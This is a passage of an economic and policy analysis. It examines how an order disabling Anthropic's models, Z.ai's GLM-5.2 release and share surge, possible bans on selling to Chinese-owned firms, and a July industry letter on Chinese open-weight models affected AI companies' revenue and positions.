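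These reports were made within days of the order and mostly describe what people intended or expected, so they don't show how many customers left. Some who wanted an alternative could find one in the United States. Gordon reported that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. If it did, Anthropic would lose a customer without a Chinese developer benefiting.

In the week of the shutdown, Chinese companies had the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many models. This supports the second prediction less than it seems to, because the order came only on the Friday and most of that week's use must have come before it. Gordon wrote that demand for Chinese models on the platform had already overtaken demand for American ones. Price probably explains more of that demand than fear of losing access does. OpenRouter is also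 only one platform, and large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost many sales. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, although it thought that open models could do many of the tasks behind that figure. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of $44 billion, so the higher figure suggests that sales were still climbing late in the year. Some foreign customers may still have left, and fast growth elsewhere could easily hide the lost revenue.

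### The jump in Z.ai's shares

Z.ai, or Zhipu, trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. On Monday 15 June its shares rose by as much as 48% and closed almost 33% higher, adding more than HK$160 billion (about $20 billion) to its market value. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Shen that the market had "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

Z.ai announced the full release of its GLM-5.2 model on Saturday, as Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, though some accounts date the release to Monday. Anthropic had disabled its models on Friday, after the Hong Kong market had closed for the week. Monday was investors' first chance to respond to either event, so we can't tell from the share price how much each one mattered. Z.ai had also promised to publish the weights later that week,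 and it was selling access through a subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans.

MiniMax, which is also listed in Hong Kong, was up only 2% at a point in the day when Z.ai was up 37%, according to TMTPost's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%*. If investors had expected customers to leave American models for Chinese ones in general, MiniMax should have gained more. The difference is some evidence that investors were responding largely to Z.ai's own model, or to how it had taken advantage of the moment.

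Z.ai's shares were also volatile. They had risen 43% in one day in February, after the company raised its prices, and even after the June rise they stood about a quarter below their 29 May high, according to iFeng's *智谱，单日市值涨超1600亿港元* (2026). At the close on 15 June, the market valued Z.ai at roughly 800 times its 2025 revenue. At that valuation, a small change in long-term expectations can move the price a great deal. Early shareholders were also due to be free to sell from 8 July. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether the rally reflected a real shift in technology or a frenzy over a stock with few shares available to trade.

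The rise lasted more than a day. By 22 June, Z.ai's market value had passed HK$1 trillion, more than 50% above Monday's close, according to *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026). But by then GLM-5.2 had also ranked second in the world on a web development list, behind Fable 5, which gave investors another reason to buy. Z.ai's clearer gain was that the higher share price made it cheaper to raise money. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was weighing a multibillion-dollar share sale.

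### What American sellers could lose

Anthropic expected its 2025 ownership ban to cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when it was taking in about $5 billion a year. If that means $200 million to $300 million, the expected loss was 4% to 6% of its annual revenue. The estimate covers customers controlled from any country Anthropic doesn't support, not only China. Microsoft expected more than $1 billion a year from ByteDance, though part of that pays for ordinary cloud services.

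As a rough guess from these figures, a ban on selling models to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based, might cost American sellers between several hundred million and a few billion dollars a year. That would be a serious loss for the sales teams concerned but a small one for Microsoft, whose whole Chinese business brought in about 1.5% of its revenue in 2024.

Outsiders can't estimate the sales in Singapore even that roughly, because OpenAI and Google published no revenue from these customers. If each of the three groups spent as much each month as TikTok reportedly spent through Microsoft in March 2024, the total would be about $720 million a year. If each group had 50 engineers spending $200 a month each, the total would be $360,000 a year.

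Cutting off access would cost OpenAI and Google less in profit than in revenue. A provider that stops serving a customer saves the cost of running the model, and if it is short of chips, it can sell the same capacity to someone else. Neither company has disclosed its profit margin on the Singapore accounts or whether other customers were waiting for capacity.

AI companies could lose more money from other customers doubting their supply than from the ban itself. If Anthropic lost 1% of its $65 billion annualised revenue because foreign buyers no longer trusted its supply, that would be $650 million a year, at least twice what it expected to lose by refusing Chinese-owned companies. There is no good evidence on whether a ban limited to those companies would put off other customers, but the effect would probably be no larger than that of the much broader June order.

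### The July letter on Chinese models

Two weeks after the Singapore sales became public, American AI companies were arguing about the reverse, American access to Chinese models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models in the United States. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Meta, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity were among those who signed it, and Microsoft later posted a longer list that included OpenAI, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

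Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that he too opposed banning open models and considered such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned with limiting chip exports to China, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, and testing all models for safety. He also doubted the letter's claim that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than hackers.

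OpenAI's position is less clear. The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026) grouped it with Anthropic and cited five people who said that both had raised concerns with officials in Washington about Chinese open models. A company can raise concerns without wanting a ban, so this doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's signature.

Forlini was sceptical of everyone's motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, which also signed, builds programming tools on other companies' models. Its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese models. OpenAI may have worried that a government that bans one kind of model will interfere with others.

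A company's view on Chinese models in the United States doesn't determine whether it should sell its own models to Chinese companies. Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese models but refuses to sell to Chinese companies. Microsoft signed the letter and sells to Chinese companies even on the mainland. A developer could also, without contradicting itself, want Chinese competitors kept out of its home market while selling to Alibaba in Singapore, which might be the most profitable combination.

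The two restrictions would also affect different companies. A ban on Chinese models would take a cheap tool away from American companies such as Replit, but the Singapore subsidiaries could still buy from OpenAI. A ban on sales to Chinese-owned customers would leave Replit free to use Kimi. An American company that runs a Chinese model may worry about hidden flaws in the software the model produces, while OpenAI worries that a Chinese customer will copy its model.
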